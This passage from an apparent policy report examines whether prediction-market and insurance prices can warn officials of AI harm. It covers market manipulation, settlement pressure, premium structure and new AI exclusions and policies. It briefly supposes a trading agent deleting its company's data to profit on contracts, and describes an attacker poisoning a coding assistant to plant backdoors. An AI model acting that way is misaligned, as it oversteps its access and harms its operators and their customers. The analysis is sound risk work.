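The cheapest offer is now 15 cents. For about $100, the activist has moved the price by ten cents and may have set off the official's alarm. If the true chance of an incident is 4%, her 1,050 contracts are worth $42, so her expected loss is about $58. If 10,000 contracts were on offer at each cent, the purchase would cost $9,500 and her expected loss would be $5,500. Keeping the price at 15 cents costs more, because she has to buy whatever new sellers offer.

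Hiding a danger can be more attractive than inventing one. If the true chance of an incident is 15%, a developer acting through a friend could sell 105 contracts at each price from 14 cents down to 5 cents. He would collect $99.75 and have to set aside about $950 to cover the possible payout. His expected loss is also about $58, but 85% of the time the incident doesn't happen and he makes a profit, so he may look like a good forecaster to the exchange.

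Fear of insiders makes manipulation easier. Someone considering selling a contract at 15 cents can't tell whether the buyer is an activist trying to push up the price or an engineer who has seen a failed safety test. Because it might be the engineer, it is safer not to sell, and the false price lasts longer. A credible ban on insider trading would therefore help to correct manipulated prices, though it would also keep insiders' information out of the market.

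Spreading lies is a cheaper way to move a contract's price than trading. In July 2026 the CFTC settled a case against former congressman George Santos, who had traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he had tried to move the price in his favour by posting misleading messages about his plans. He had to give up $17,569.98, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stay out of trading for three years. A fake leak of an AI company's test results could also move a price, and outsiders would find it harder to check.

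**Wash trading** means trading with oneself or a partner to create fake volume. A study that Macey and Enriques cite estimates that it made up about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume. Some traders do it because they hope the platform will reward activity with crypto tokens, and platforms benefit from looking busy. It usually doesn't move the price, but it can mislead an official who treats high volume as evidence that the price reflects many people's judgments.

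### Interfering with settlement

A trader who can't change an event may still be able to change how the contract on it is settled. Ferentinos, Borsky and Guillory (2026), in *Why Prediction Markets Need Trust and Safety Professionals*, describe a reporter who had covered a missile strike and who said people threatened him and offered him money to influence his reporting, because it could affect the settlement of a high-value contract.

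Contracts on AI harm would be especially vulnerable to traders pressuring the people whose accounts decide the payout, because it is often debatable whether AI caused the harm. If a contract on chatbot deaths settles on newspaper reports, the wording of one article could be worth thousands of dollars to a trader. Traders might also press a grieving family, a coroner or the editor of an incident database. Having a government agency decide instead would protect journalists but could put officials under the same pressure.

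The contract on the number of incident reports in California has a less obvious version of the problem, because whether a strange episode counts as a "critical safety incident" is partly a matter of judgement. If the total stands at four and the contract pays at five, a developer's compliance officer with a secret position could profit by filing a doubtful report or delaying a valid one. This would distort both the contract's price and the safety record, which regulators use for much more than watching a market.

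### Paying people to cause the harm

In an earlier US government attempt to use a market for warnings, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the Policy Analysis Market to forecast events in the Middle East, including coups and changes in the stability of governments. Critics found that its example events included assassinations, and one example shown to Congress was a biological attack on Israel. Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project on July 28, 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

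The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned of a moral hazard because participants could profit from an attack. They could also trade to mislead the officials watching the prices. Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, said the market "could provide an incentive to actually commit acts of terrorism". Robin Hanson, who helped design the market and later ran the manipulation experiment with Oprea and Porter, replied that the stakes were too small to finance terrorism.

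Hanson's reply is fairly persuasive for large AI incidents. In the thin market above, someone who bought every contract up to 14 cents and then caused the incident would make about $950. A deeper market would pay more, as Van Dyke's alleged profit shows. But an attacker who can shut down a hospital network can already demand a ransom in the millions or bet against the owner's shares.

Even a weak incentive can matter if the harm is large enough. If listing a contract raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one in 100,000, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, and a slightly useful warning could justify it. If the increase is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $1 million a year, which is a lot for a warning based on a few thousand dollars of trading. Nobody knows the true increase, but it is probably near zero for most catastrophes, because few people who could cause one need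 a few hundred thousand dollars.

The objection is stronger for small incidents, because more people can cause them. An engineer can take a service offline for an hour and claim it was a mistake. For this reason, Macey and Enriques would presume against listing contracts on website outages and blackouts, with exceptions where there are good safeguards or businesses need the contracts for hedging. A similar presumption would also apply to the contract on withdrawing a model, and would remove several of the contracts an official might want most.

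AI agents that trade could also cause harm for profit without any person intending it. Suppose a company gives one agent access to both its trading account and its customer database, and tells it to increase profits. The agent could buy contracts that pay out if the company loses data, and then delete the data. There is no known case of this, and a competent company would not give one agent both kinds of access. A more ordinary worry is that thousands of agents running on the same model may make the same trade, so a price that seems to combine many opinions reflects only one.

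### Position limits and identity checks

A **position limit** caps how much one trader can hold, and so how much anyone can gain by trading on a secret or committing a crime. For cheap contracts, the limit should apply to the payout instead of the stake. Kalshi at first let traders stake up to $25,000 on an outcome, according to White. At 5 cents a contract, that would buy 500,000 contracts paying $1 each, if enough people were willing to sell, and bring a profit of $475,000 if the event happened. The Iowa market forecast elections well despite its $500 limit, but a low limit gives an expert less reason to spend a week studying an obscure AI system.

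Limits work only if the exchange knows who its customers are, because otherwise one person can open many accounts or have agents open them. Allwork.Space reports that Kalshi plans to require users to disclose their employment before they trade in certain high-risk markets. That should catch careless employees who trade on inside information, but not relatives who trade on it for them.

According to Katten's summary of the Justice Department's account, Van Dyke first tried and failed to open an account at a CFTC-regulated exchange, then used a virtual private network to reach an overseas market. Strict identity checks may have kept him off the regulated exchange, but they did not stop him from trading. If AI insiders do the same, the regulated price will reflect less insider trading but also less information, and the offshore price may reflect secrets that no official can trace to a source.

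Insurance law limits the incentive to cause harm by requiring buyers to have a stake in what they insure. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 voided life policies bought by people with no such stake in the insured person's life, and American courts developed similar rules. An exchange that adopted this rule would lose most of its traders, because a well-informed stranger usually loses nothing when a hospital's AI system fails. A hospital that buys insurance paying no more than its loss has little reason to want the failure, and it has to answer the insurer's questions about the system before it gets a price.

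## How much of an insurance price reflects risk

An insurer can question a hospital about its AI system and learn things that a trader on a prediction market usually can't. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the usual target for claims at only 40% to 60% of premiums, so the rest of the price can change even when the risk doesn't.

### What a premium pays for

Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for a policy that covers up to $1 million of harm from its AI system. The insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums, so it expects claims of $12,000 a year on this policy. The other $8,000 has to cover profit, a charge for uncertainty and capital, and expenses such as commissions and salaries.

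The insurer needs capital because it collects $20,000 but may owe $1 million. Investors supply that capital and want a return on it. After a costly hurricane season, they may demand a much higher return, even on policies unrelated to weather. The split of the $8,000 in the table below is invented.

| Part of the premium | Capital is plentiful | Capital is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $12,000 (60%) | $12,000 (40%) |
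| Expenses | $5,000 (25%) | $7,500 (25%) |
| Charge for uncertainty and capital | $2,000 (10%) | $9,000 (30%) |
| Profit | $1,000 (5%) | $1,500 (5%) |
| Premium | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The totals come from a simplified version of the equation in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations*:

Premium = expected claims / (1 − the share of the premium that goes to everything else)

The premium has risen by half, although the insurer expects the same amount of harm as before. An official who still assumes that 60% of the premium goes to claims will think expected claims have risen to $18,000. Changes in interest rates can mislead her too. Insurers invest premiums until they pay claims, so they can charge less for the same risk when rates rise.

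The charge for uncertainty matters a great deal for AI because insurers have little experience of it. In surveys reported in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993), actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) were all averse to ambiguity, meaning that they disliked risks whose probability they did not know. *Ambiguity and Insurance* offers the explanation that an insurer that wants to keep its chance of ruin low needs more capital when estimates of that chance vary widely, and it charges customers for that capital. An AI premium could therefore fall as insurers learn more, even if AI systems become somewhat more dangerous.

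Competition can instead push a new product's price down. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, notes that companies entering a new market may charge too little in order to win customers and collect data on their losses. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these effects is larger.

### From a premium to a probability

Expected claims of $12,000 could reflect a 1.2% yearly chance of an incident if every claim reaches the $1 million limit, or a 6% chance if the average claim is $200,000. So an official who sees the premium double can't tell whether the insurer expects twice as many incidents or incidents that cost twice as much.

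Engineers and economists had to deal with the same problem when they tried to infer the chance of a nuclear accident from insurance prices. A 1981 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, concentrated on losses large enough to reach the policy limit. In simplified form, its calculation is:

Chance of a limit loss = premium × loss ratio × share of expected claims that come from limit losses / policy limit

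If losses that reach the policy limit make up half of the expected claims on the $20,000 policy, the chance of such a loss is 0.6%. To calculate this chance, an official would need the insurer's own figures for the loss ratio and for the share of expected claims that comes from these losses, and neither appears on the policy.

The nuclear record is still rather encouraging. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented in 1973. Insurers were charging $1,000 for each million dollars of cover between $40 million and $95 million. About 58% of the premium, or $580 per million, was available for claims, which implied that a reactor had about a 1 in 1,700 chance each year of an accident that large.

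In 1979, after US reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years, an accident at Three Mile Island led to $25 million in damage claims. Insurers' premiums had implied that an accident of that size would happen once in about 1,060 reactor-years, while the government's main safety study had implied once in 33,000. One accident can't establish a rate, but Wood calculated that if the government's estimate had been right, there would have been only a 1.5% chance of such an accident happening so soon.

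This is evidence that an insurance price can be a decent forecast, but Wood doesn't show that premiums rose before the accident and so gave a warning. He also describes a price floor that would have made premiums a poor warning of larger accidents. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. With that floor, the chance of a very large accident could have risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 without giving insurers a reason to raise the price.

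### Harm that the premium leaves out

Policy limits make premiums understate expected harm, because the insurer doesn't pay for losses above the limit. If a policy has a $1 million limit and the insurer sees a 1.2% chance of a $1 million loss, its expected claims are $12,000. If the loss would instead be $50 million, expected harm rises from $12,000 to $600,000, but expected claims are still $12,000, so the premium could stay the same.

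A liability premium also leaves out losses for which no court would award money. Trout's example is the decline of American newsrooms, which has so many causes that nobody could say which company should pay for it. The premium also leaves out losses to people who have a good claim but cannot sue in practice, such as a job applicant who never learns that a hiring system wrongly rejected her. Both gaps make premiums understate the harm. Changes in the law can also distort premiums. If a court ruling makes it easier for rejected applicants to sue, premiums will rise even though the hiring systems are no worse.

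**Companies that could not pay** for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. A start-up with $2 million in assets loses about $2 million whether its system does $5 million or $500 million of damage, so it gains little from cover above $2 million. This also makes the signal too low, and the most dangerous company in a market may add very little to total premiums.

### Premiums that rise for the wrong reason or too late

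**Customers often know their own risk better than the insurer does.** Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 0.6% yearly chance of a $1 million loss and the other half have a 1.8% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart. The average is 1.2%, so it charges everybody $20,000. The safer customers would pay only $10,000 if the insurer could identify them, so many of them go without insurance. Once only the riskier half remain, the insurer has to charge $30,000.

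The official sees the same 50% price increase as when capital became scarce, and again nothing has become more dangerous. The price overstates the risk for the market as a whole, but it understates the risk from a company that successfully hides a fault, which is the case she would most like to know about.

Correlated losses, which hit many customers at once, can raise or lower the price of a policy. The insurer may hold more capital against them and charge more than expected claims alone would justify. Or it may cap or exclude them, in which case the price leaves out most of that risk.

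The reinsurer Gen Re prefers to deal with such losses through policy wording. Its paper *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* describes a hypothetical insurer that has sold 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, at an average premium of $15,000. 4,000 of its customers use the same AI coding assistant. If an attacker poisoned the assistant's model so that it recommended code with a hidden back door, claims could reach $8 billion, against $150 million in premiums. Nobody can estimate the chance of this from past losses, but a cap of $100,000 per policy would limit total claims to $400 million.

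The cap is sensible for the insurer, but it nearly removes the signal from the price. If the yearly chance of such an attack rises from 0.1% to 1%, expected claims rise by an average of $7,200 per policy without the cap but by only $360 with it, which is about 2% of the premium. An official who watched only prices would probably miss this tenfold increase in the danger and would learn more from the policy wording.

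**State regulation of rates** delays price changes. Insurers in the main regulated market must file their rates with state insurance departments, and in some states the department must approve an increase before customers pay it. During the delay, the price is too low if the risk is growing and too high if it is shrinking.

Annual renewal adds to the delay, because most customers pay a fixed price for the year. If renewal dates fall evenly through the year and the insurer doubles its rate from $20,000 to $40,000, the average premium across its policies is about $21,700 after one month and $25,000 after three. Quotes for new policies would show the increase on the first day.

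### Working backwards from filed prices

The most developed method of inferring losses from premiums comes from cyber insurance. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) inferred losses from the rate schedules that insurers file with regulators. They found 131 filings in California and narrowed them to 26 schedules dating from 2008 to 2018.

A rate schedule gives a base price and a set of factors that multiply it. In one example, the base price for a retailer with $50 million in revenue is $5,225. If the retailer bears the first $25,000 of any loss (the deductible), the insurer multiplies the price by 0.95. The factors for a $1 million limit and for retail businesses are both 1, so the price is $4,964. Raising the limit to $2 million multiplies that by 1.132, so the second million dollars of cover costs only $655.

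If that $655 equals expected claims, the insurer expects to pay $655 a year for the part of losses between roughly $1 million and $2 million. The annual chance of a loss exceeding a given amount, averaged across that range, is then about 0.07%. With prices at many limits and deductibles, a regulator can estimate how quickly the insurer thinks the chance of a loss falls as its size increases.

Woods and colleagues calculated 6,828 such prices for a hypothetical retailer with $50 million in revenue. They then worked through each insurer's prices as follows:

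1. Choose a type of probability curve for the size of the retailer's yearly losses. They tried six, including the lognormal, Pareto and gamma distributions.
2. Guess the curve's parameters and calculate what the insurer should expect to pay at each limit and deductible.
3. Compare these amounts with the filed prices and calculate the average percentage error.
4. Change the parameters and repeat. The computer tests many guesses at once, and each guess moves towards its own best result so far and the best result of the whole group. This technique is called particle swarm optimisation.
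5. Keep the curve that fits best, then average the best curves for all 26 schedules.

The gamma distribution fitted 16 of the 26 schedules best, with an average error of 22% across all 26. Under the combined curve, the retailer had a 2.3% chance each year of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000 a year.

The $428,000 figure is hard to believe when the average base price for this cover was about $7,200. It comes mostly from losses far above the policy limits, where prices contain no information because an insurer pays the same amount whether a loss exceeds the limit by a dollar or a billion. More than half of the figure comes from losses of $1 billion to $10 billion in the curve fitted to a single schedule, and a retailer of this size would go bankrupt long before losing that much. Without that schedule, the expected loss falls to about $193,000,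 but the 2.3% hardly changes. The method therefore deserves more weight for medium-sized losses than for catastrophes.

Woods and colleagues also treated the whole premium as expected claims. If 60% of it goes to claims, the 2.3% becomes about 1.4%. They assumed that losses at different companies are independent, and they did not allow for the underwriting cycle. Customers may also pay more or less than the filed price, since underwriters can often multiply it by between 0.75 and 1.25 for each of several customer features. With three such adjustments, a filed price of $20,000 could become a quote of between $8,400 and $39,000.

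A more basic problem for early warning is that the method combines ten years of filings into one curve, so it can't show whether the risk rose during that time. Filings may also be too infrequent to show a rise. Only three insurers in the data updated their prices for the same policy, and one of them waited nine years before cutting its price by more than 40%.

The method would work for AI only if many insurers charged a separate price for AI harm and filed it. New kinds of cover usually start in the "excess and surplus" market, according to Trout, where insurers take on unusual risks and mostly don't have to file their rates. The prices would also have to vary with the limit and deductible. Woods and colleagues discarded 40 cyber filings with flat rates, and earlier research quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017) found that many insurers used flat rates. The official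 would also need new prices at least every few months, all for the same hypothetical company, since a real company's premium might rise only because the company had grown.

Most of all, the insurers would need to know something about the AI systems they cover. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a missing step between observing how an AI agent behaves and estimating the losses an insurance contract must cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nuclear insurers took a similar step by using engineering inspections, and varied premiums by up to about 40% based on the results. If AI insurers set prices mainly by a customer's revenue and industry, no statistical method can recover a judgement about the customer's AI systems from those prices.

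### What a refusal to insure means

An insurer that thinks $20,000 is too little for the $1 million policy can ask for $100,000. It can also refuse to sell the policy, or exclude AI from a broader one. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that several large insurers have recently sought permission to exclude AI. A refusal leaves the official with no price, but it is still a decision by a company whose business is accepting risks.

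An insurer may refuse or limit cover because it thinks the risk is very high. Wood considered this and two other possible reasons why nuclear insurers refused to cover more than $95 million. They might have thought a larger accident very unlikely but feared that it would happen before they had collected enough premiums to pay for it. Or the institutions of the time might not have allowed for such cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that a risk can also be uninsurable because losses aren't accidental or because no price suits both sides.

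An insurer's refusal to cover a risk may tell regulators little about whether the risk has changed, as happened with terrorism insurance. Trout writes that before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks they excluded it or raised prices sharply, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The danger was surely not zero before the attacks, and it is very unlikely to have grown that much in a few months. Insurers changed their terms mainly because they had lost a lot of capital and had noticed a risk they had been ignoring.

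Trout expects much the same caution about catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover would probably be unavailable much beyond $500 million. Taken at face value and assuming a 60% loss ratio, those prices imply a 3.6% to 6% yearly chance of a loss that reaches the limit. But a large part of the price may well be a charge for insurers' uncertainty about the risk.

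Refusals by many insurers are also less independent than they look, so thirty new exclusions may reflect a single decision. Insurers often rely on the same few reinsurers, and if one of these stops covering a risk, dozens of insurers may exclude it at their next renewal. Market rules can have the same effect. Gen Re notes, for example, that Lloyd's of London requires separate cyber-attack policies in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks.

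A selective refusal is easier to interpret. If an insurer covers most hospitals that use AI but turns down those that use a particular diagnostic system, scarce capital and general uncertainty about AI can't easily explain the difference. The insurer may have found a fault, or it may only be reacting to one bad claim, but the official knows which system to ask about.

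## AI cover that insurers sell and exclude

A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI, but ordinary business policies that don't mention AI probably still cover most of the insured AI risk. Their premiums include no separate charge for that risk, so officials can't see its price rise or fall. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from some of these ordinary policies. When an insurer uses that wording, the premium no longer reflects the excluded risk.

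### How ordinary policies come to cover AI

Suppose a chatbot on a hardware shop's website tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. The shop's general liability policy pays for bodily injury to outsiders. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer will probably have to pay, just as it would if a shop assistant had given the advice.

Other kinds of harm fall under other policies.

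| Policy | What it ordinarily pays for | An AI harm it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to outsiders, damage to their property, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel | A chatbot falsely accuses a competitor of fraud |
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions (E&O) | Clients' financial losses from bad work | An accountant files a tax return that contains an AI system's mistakes |
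| Cyber | Data breaches, and attacks on computer systems | An attacker tricks an AI agent into sending out customer records |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders | Shareholders sue executives who exaggerated what the company's AI could do |
| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants | A hiring system rejects older applicants |

Silent cover is cover for a new risk that the policy neither names nor excludes. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, applies the idea to cyber policies and technology companies' errors and omissions (E&O) policies. Silent cover arises mostly by accident, because insurers wrote these policies to pay for a type of damage, whatever tool caused it, and based their prices on claims from years when few businesses used chatbots. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), an explainer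 from Tufts University's Fletcher School, notes that cyber and general liability insurance already cover many AI risks.

The price of silent AI cover is nearly impossible to see. Suppose AI causes 0.5% of the claims on an insurer's general liability policies. If AI claims double, total claims rise by 0.5%, and a $10,000 premium should rise by about $50. No official could distinguish that increase from ordinary changes in premiums.

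Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, and claims under them could end in dispute, according to a think tank's report covered by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. AI agents make disputes more likely because a cyber policy typically pays when somebody gets into a system without permission, but an agent may delete records that its own company gave it access to. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, cites agents' use of permissions they already have as one reason it is unclear which losses existing policies cover.

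### What the new exclusions remove

The standard exclusions come from Verisk, whose ISO unit writes model wording for American insurers. PYMNTS cites an estimate that ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. Insurers can attach any of three optional forms, which Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes. (The Big "I" is a trade association for insurance agents.)

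**CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from the main general liability policy. If the hardware shop's policy included this form, the insurer would not pay for the customer's injuries or for a libel by the chatbot.

CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so the insurer would refuse a libel claim but would still have to pay for bodily injuries.

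**CG 35 08** applies to separate policies for products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. It could affect a manufacturer that lets an AI system write the safety instructions for a power saw.

A count of "AI exclusions" therefore combines exclusions for different kinds of harm. CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 are the relevant forms for an official who worries about physical harm. An insurer that attaches CG 40 48 is probably concerned about libel and copyright.

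All three forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Software that steers a car does not obviously create "content or responses", so a court might well decide that an exclusion with this definition doesn't apply to it. Such software can be dangerous. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software, and awarded more than $240 million.

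The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further, with an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Because an allegation is enough, the insurer could refuse to pay if a client sues an accountant over a bad tax return and alleges in passing that the accountant used AI, even if that is false. The exclusion also applies if the policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's work came from an AI system, according to Carrier Management, a trade publication.

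### How many insurers have adopted them

State filings are the best public evidence of what AI cover insurers sell and exclude, because insurers in the main regulated market generally have to file new wording before they use it. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports on more than 40,000 forms that the data company Insuraviews collected between January 1 and April 21. About 38% were exclusions of some kind, roughly twice as many as extended cover. Seven insurers filed more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone filed almost 28%. Insuraviews' presenters thought the insurers were mostly following ISO's wording instead of writing their own, so the filings are weak evidence that many insurers separately judged AI to be dangerous.

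About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. These policies also had about 40% of exclusions of all kinds (5,498 of the 13,858 in the ten lines of business listed), as insurers excluded pollution, war and human-trafficking claims from them too. The AI share is therefore not unusual, and it doesn't suggest that insurers fear very large AI losses in particular.

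State regulators have rarely objected. In the Insuraviews data, they had approved 41% of the filings and disapproved less than 1%, and most of the rest were presumably pending. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that regulators approved more than 80% of requests. The two figures probably cover different filings and dates. Regulators' reasons for refusing included overly broad language, missing definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI laws.

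Insurers don't have to use an approved form, however. They may file one to keep in reserve, or attach it only to the policies of customers they consider risky. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the ISO forms, told Claims Journal (republished in Carrier Management) that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that insures generative AI, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but his company sells cover for what the forms exclude. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies. The share of businesses that have lost cover is still unknown.

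### Policies written for AI

As some insurers withdraw, others sell cover for what they have removed. The products differ in what has to happen before the insurer pays.

| Seller | When the policy pays | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" causes the business a loss or leads to a claim against it | For US businesses that deploy AI agents, from January 1, 2027 |
| Testudo | Somebody makes a claim over harm from generative AI during the policy period | No developers, and no companies that modify foundation models |
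| Armilla | A tested system causes a liability or performs worse than it did in testing | Armilla must first assess the system |
| Munich Re | A system falls short of a performance level agreed in advance | The insurer must be able to measure performance |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | A covered AI agent causes a loss | The agent must pass an audit against a standard called AIUC-1 |

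Cowbell's trigger is the most interesting for a regulator because Cowbell may learn of many small failures that no regulator hears about. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a definition of "AI Incident" that includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or exposing data, as well as unsafe output, gradual changes in a model's behaviour, and discrimination. Few of these events would be serious enough for a developer to report under California's or New York's law. The policy can pay the customer's own costs, such as money an agent sent to a fraudster or charges from an agent stuck in a loop, and claims by others, including for bodily injury.

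Testudo sells its policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policies cover financial loss from AI errors, libel, infringement of intellectual property, bodily injury, property damage and accidental disclosure of data. Its typical customer is a company that has bought a chatbot from somebody else. Testudo turns developers away because their technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies are supposed to cover them. So its prices could reflect how businesses use AI, but would reflect a fault in a frontier model only through the harm the fault caused those businesses.

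Reported coverage limits are small. PYMNTS reports limits of $2 million to $50 million for standalone policies from Munich Re, Armilla and several start-ups, and AgentInsured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026) lists Testudo's limit as $9.25 million. Cowbell's announcement did not include limits or prices.

Published prices are so vague that they are nearly useless as a signal. Premiums for the standalone policies run from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand, but the matching limits are not given. If $500 bought $2 million of cover and $500,000 bought $50 million, the prices would be 0.025% and 1% of the limit. If 60% of the premium went to claims, the implied yearly chance of a loss that reaches the limit would be at most 0.015% and 0.6%, respectively. The forty-fold gap could reflect differences in the customers, the cover or the insurers' guesses.

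Few businesses seem eager to buy AI cover. In *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, Snape (2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance wholesaler CRC Specialty, thinks companies recognise the risk but may need to see real losses before they budget for cover. If he is right, insurers will collect most of their data after AI harm has become obvious, which is too late for an early warning.

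### Setting a price without past claims

An underwriter usually begins with a questionnaire. For an AI agent, the obvious questions are what it can do without a person's approval, how much it can spend and whether anyone can switch it off. The answers help the underwriter tell careful customers from careless ones, but even a careful customer may not know about a fault in the model it has bought. Testudo promises not to put customers through invasive, time-consuming audits. That makes its policy easier to sell, but its underwriters will probably know less about each system.

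Testing a model gives the insurer better evidence. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its scan-reading system will miss no more than 5% of tumours next year. The insurer tries the system on 1,000 scans that show tumours, and it misses 40, or 4%. The system will read 10,000 such scans during the year. Because both the test and the year's scans are samples, next year's miss rate could differ from the test result by chance, with a standard error of:

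√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0065

The guarantee leaves a margin of one percentage point, or about 1.5 standard errors, so there is roughly a 6% chance that the system breaks it. If the policy pays $1 million for a breach, expected claims are about $60,000. If the insurer had tested the system on 4,000 scans and found the same 4% miss rate, the chance would fall to about 0.3% and expected claims to about $3,000. The price would drop sharply because the insurer knows more about the system, even though the system is no safer.

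The calculation also assumes that next year's patients and scanners resemble those in the test. If a hospital installs a new scanner in June, the system could get worse while the premium stays fixed until renewal.

Under the AIUC-1 standard, auditors check many of an AI agent's safeguards, including its defences against attacks and its protection of customers' data, rather than testing a single promise. An audit can find problems that a questionnaire would miss. But it is weak evidence about the agent once the developer replaces the underlying model, so the standard's value as a source of warnings depends on how often auditors repeat the tests.

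For liability, insurers can also use lawsuits. Testudo tracks US lawsuits over generative AI. A study of its data by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related cases rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years, Carrier Management reports. The Intelligence Council (2026), in *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve*, puts the total number of cases above 700.

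An underwriter could turn such a count into a price. Suppose that 100,000 businesses use chatbots, that 200 of them are sued each year and that a lawsuit costs $500,000 on average. Expected claims per business are then 0.2% of $500,000, or $1,000. With a 60% loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums), the premium is about $1,670. If the number of businesses using chatbots doubles and lawsuits double with it, total harm doubles but the premium stays the same. The premium would double if lawyers found a new argument that brought twice as many lawsuits against the same 100,000 businesses, even though the chatbots were no more harmful.

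A premium based on the lawsuits in the Gallagher study would mostly reflect legal disputes that have little to do with safety. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% were for "personal injury", which here means privacy violations and misuse of personal data.

Where even lawsuits are scarce, underwriters price AI cover by comparing it with other insurance. They might start from the price of E&O cover for a human call centre, then add 25% because a faulty chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of callers. The 25% would be the underwriter's judgement, and the rest of the price would move with the E&O market. Cyber insurance is the most common comparison because it also began with little data on a fast-changing technology. EconoFact expects AI to be harder to insure because it is more complex and changing faster.

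### How frontier developers insure themselves

Frontier developers apparently have far less insurance than they might need. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) adds that another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was significantly lower. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible cost of the lawsuits against the company. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53.

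Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering paying claims with investors' money. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a **captive**, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive charges a premium, but the developer is in effect both buyer and seller, so the premium is hardly an independent estimate of the risk.

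Anthropic has since had to discuss its insurance publicly in its *Form S-1* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. The filing, which appeared on October 26, says the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing also warns that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident.

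That warning is consistent with Trout's estimate that cover for a developer would probably run out at around $500 million. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in an S-1, partly to protect against shareholder lawsuits, so the official shouldn't treat the warning as evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely.

The S-1 also discloses that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has promised some customers indemnities with no cap, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, so Anthropic takes on part of its customers' risk, and without a cap nobody can say how much.

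Sellers also reports that Anthropic faces rising costs for D&O insurance. D&O cover usually costs more when a company goes public, because shareholders can sue its leaders if the share price falls. The increase therefore may not mean that insurers are more worried about AI.

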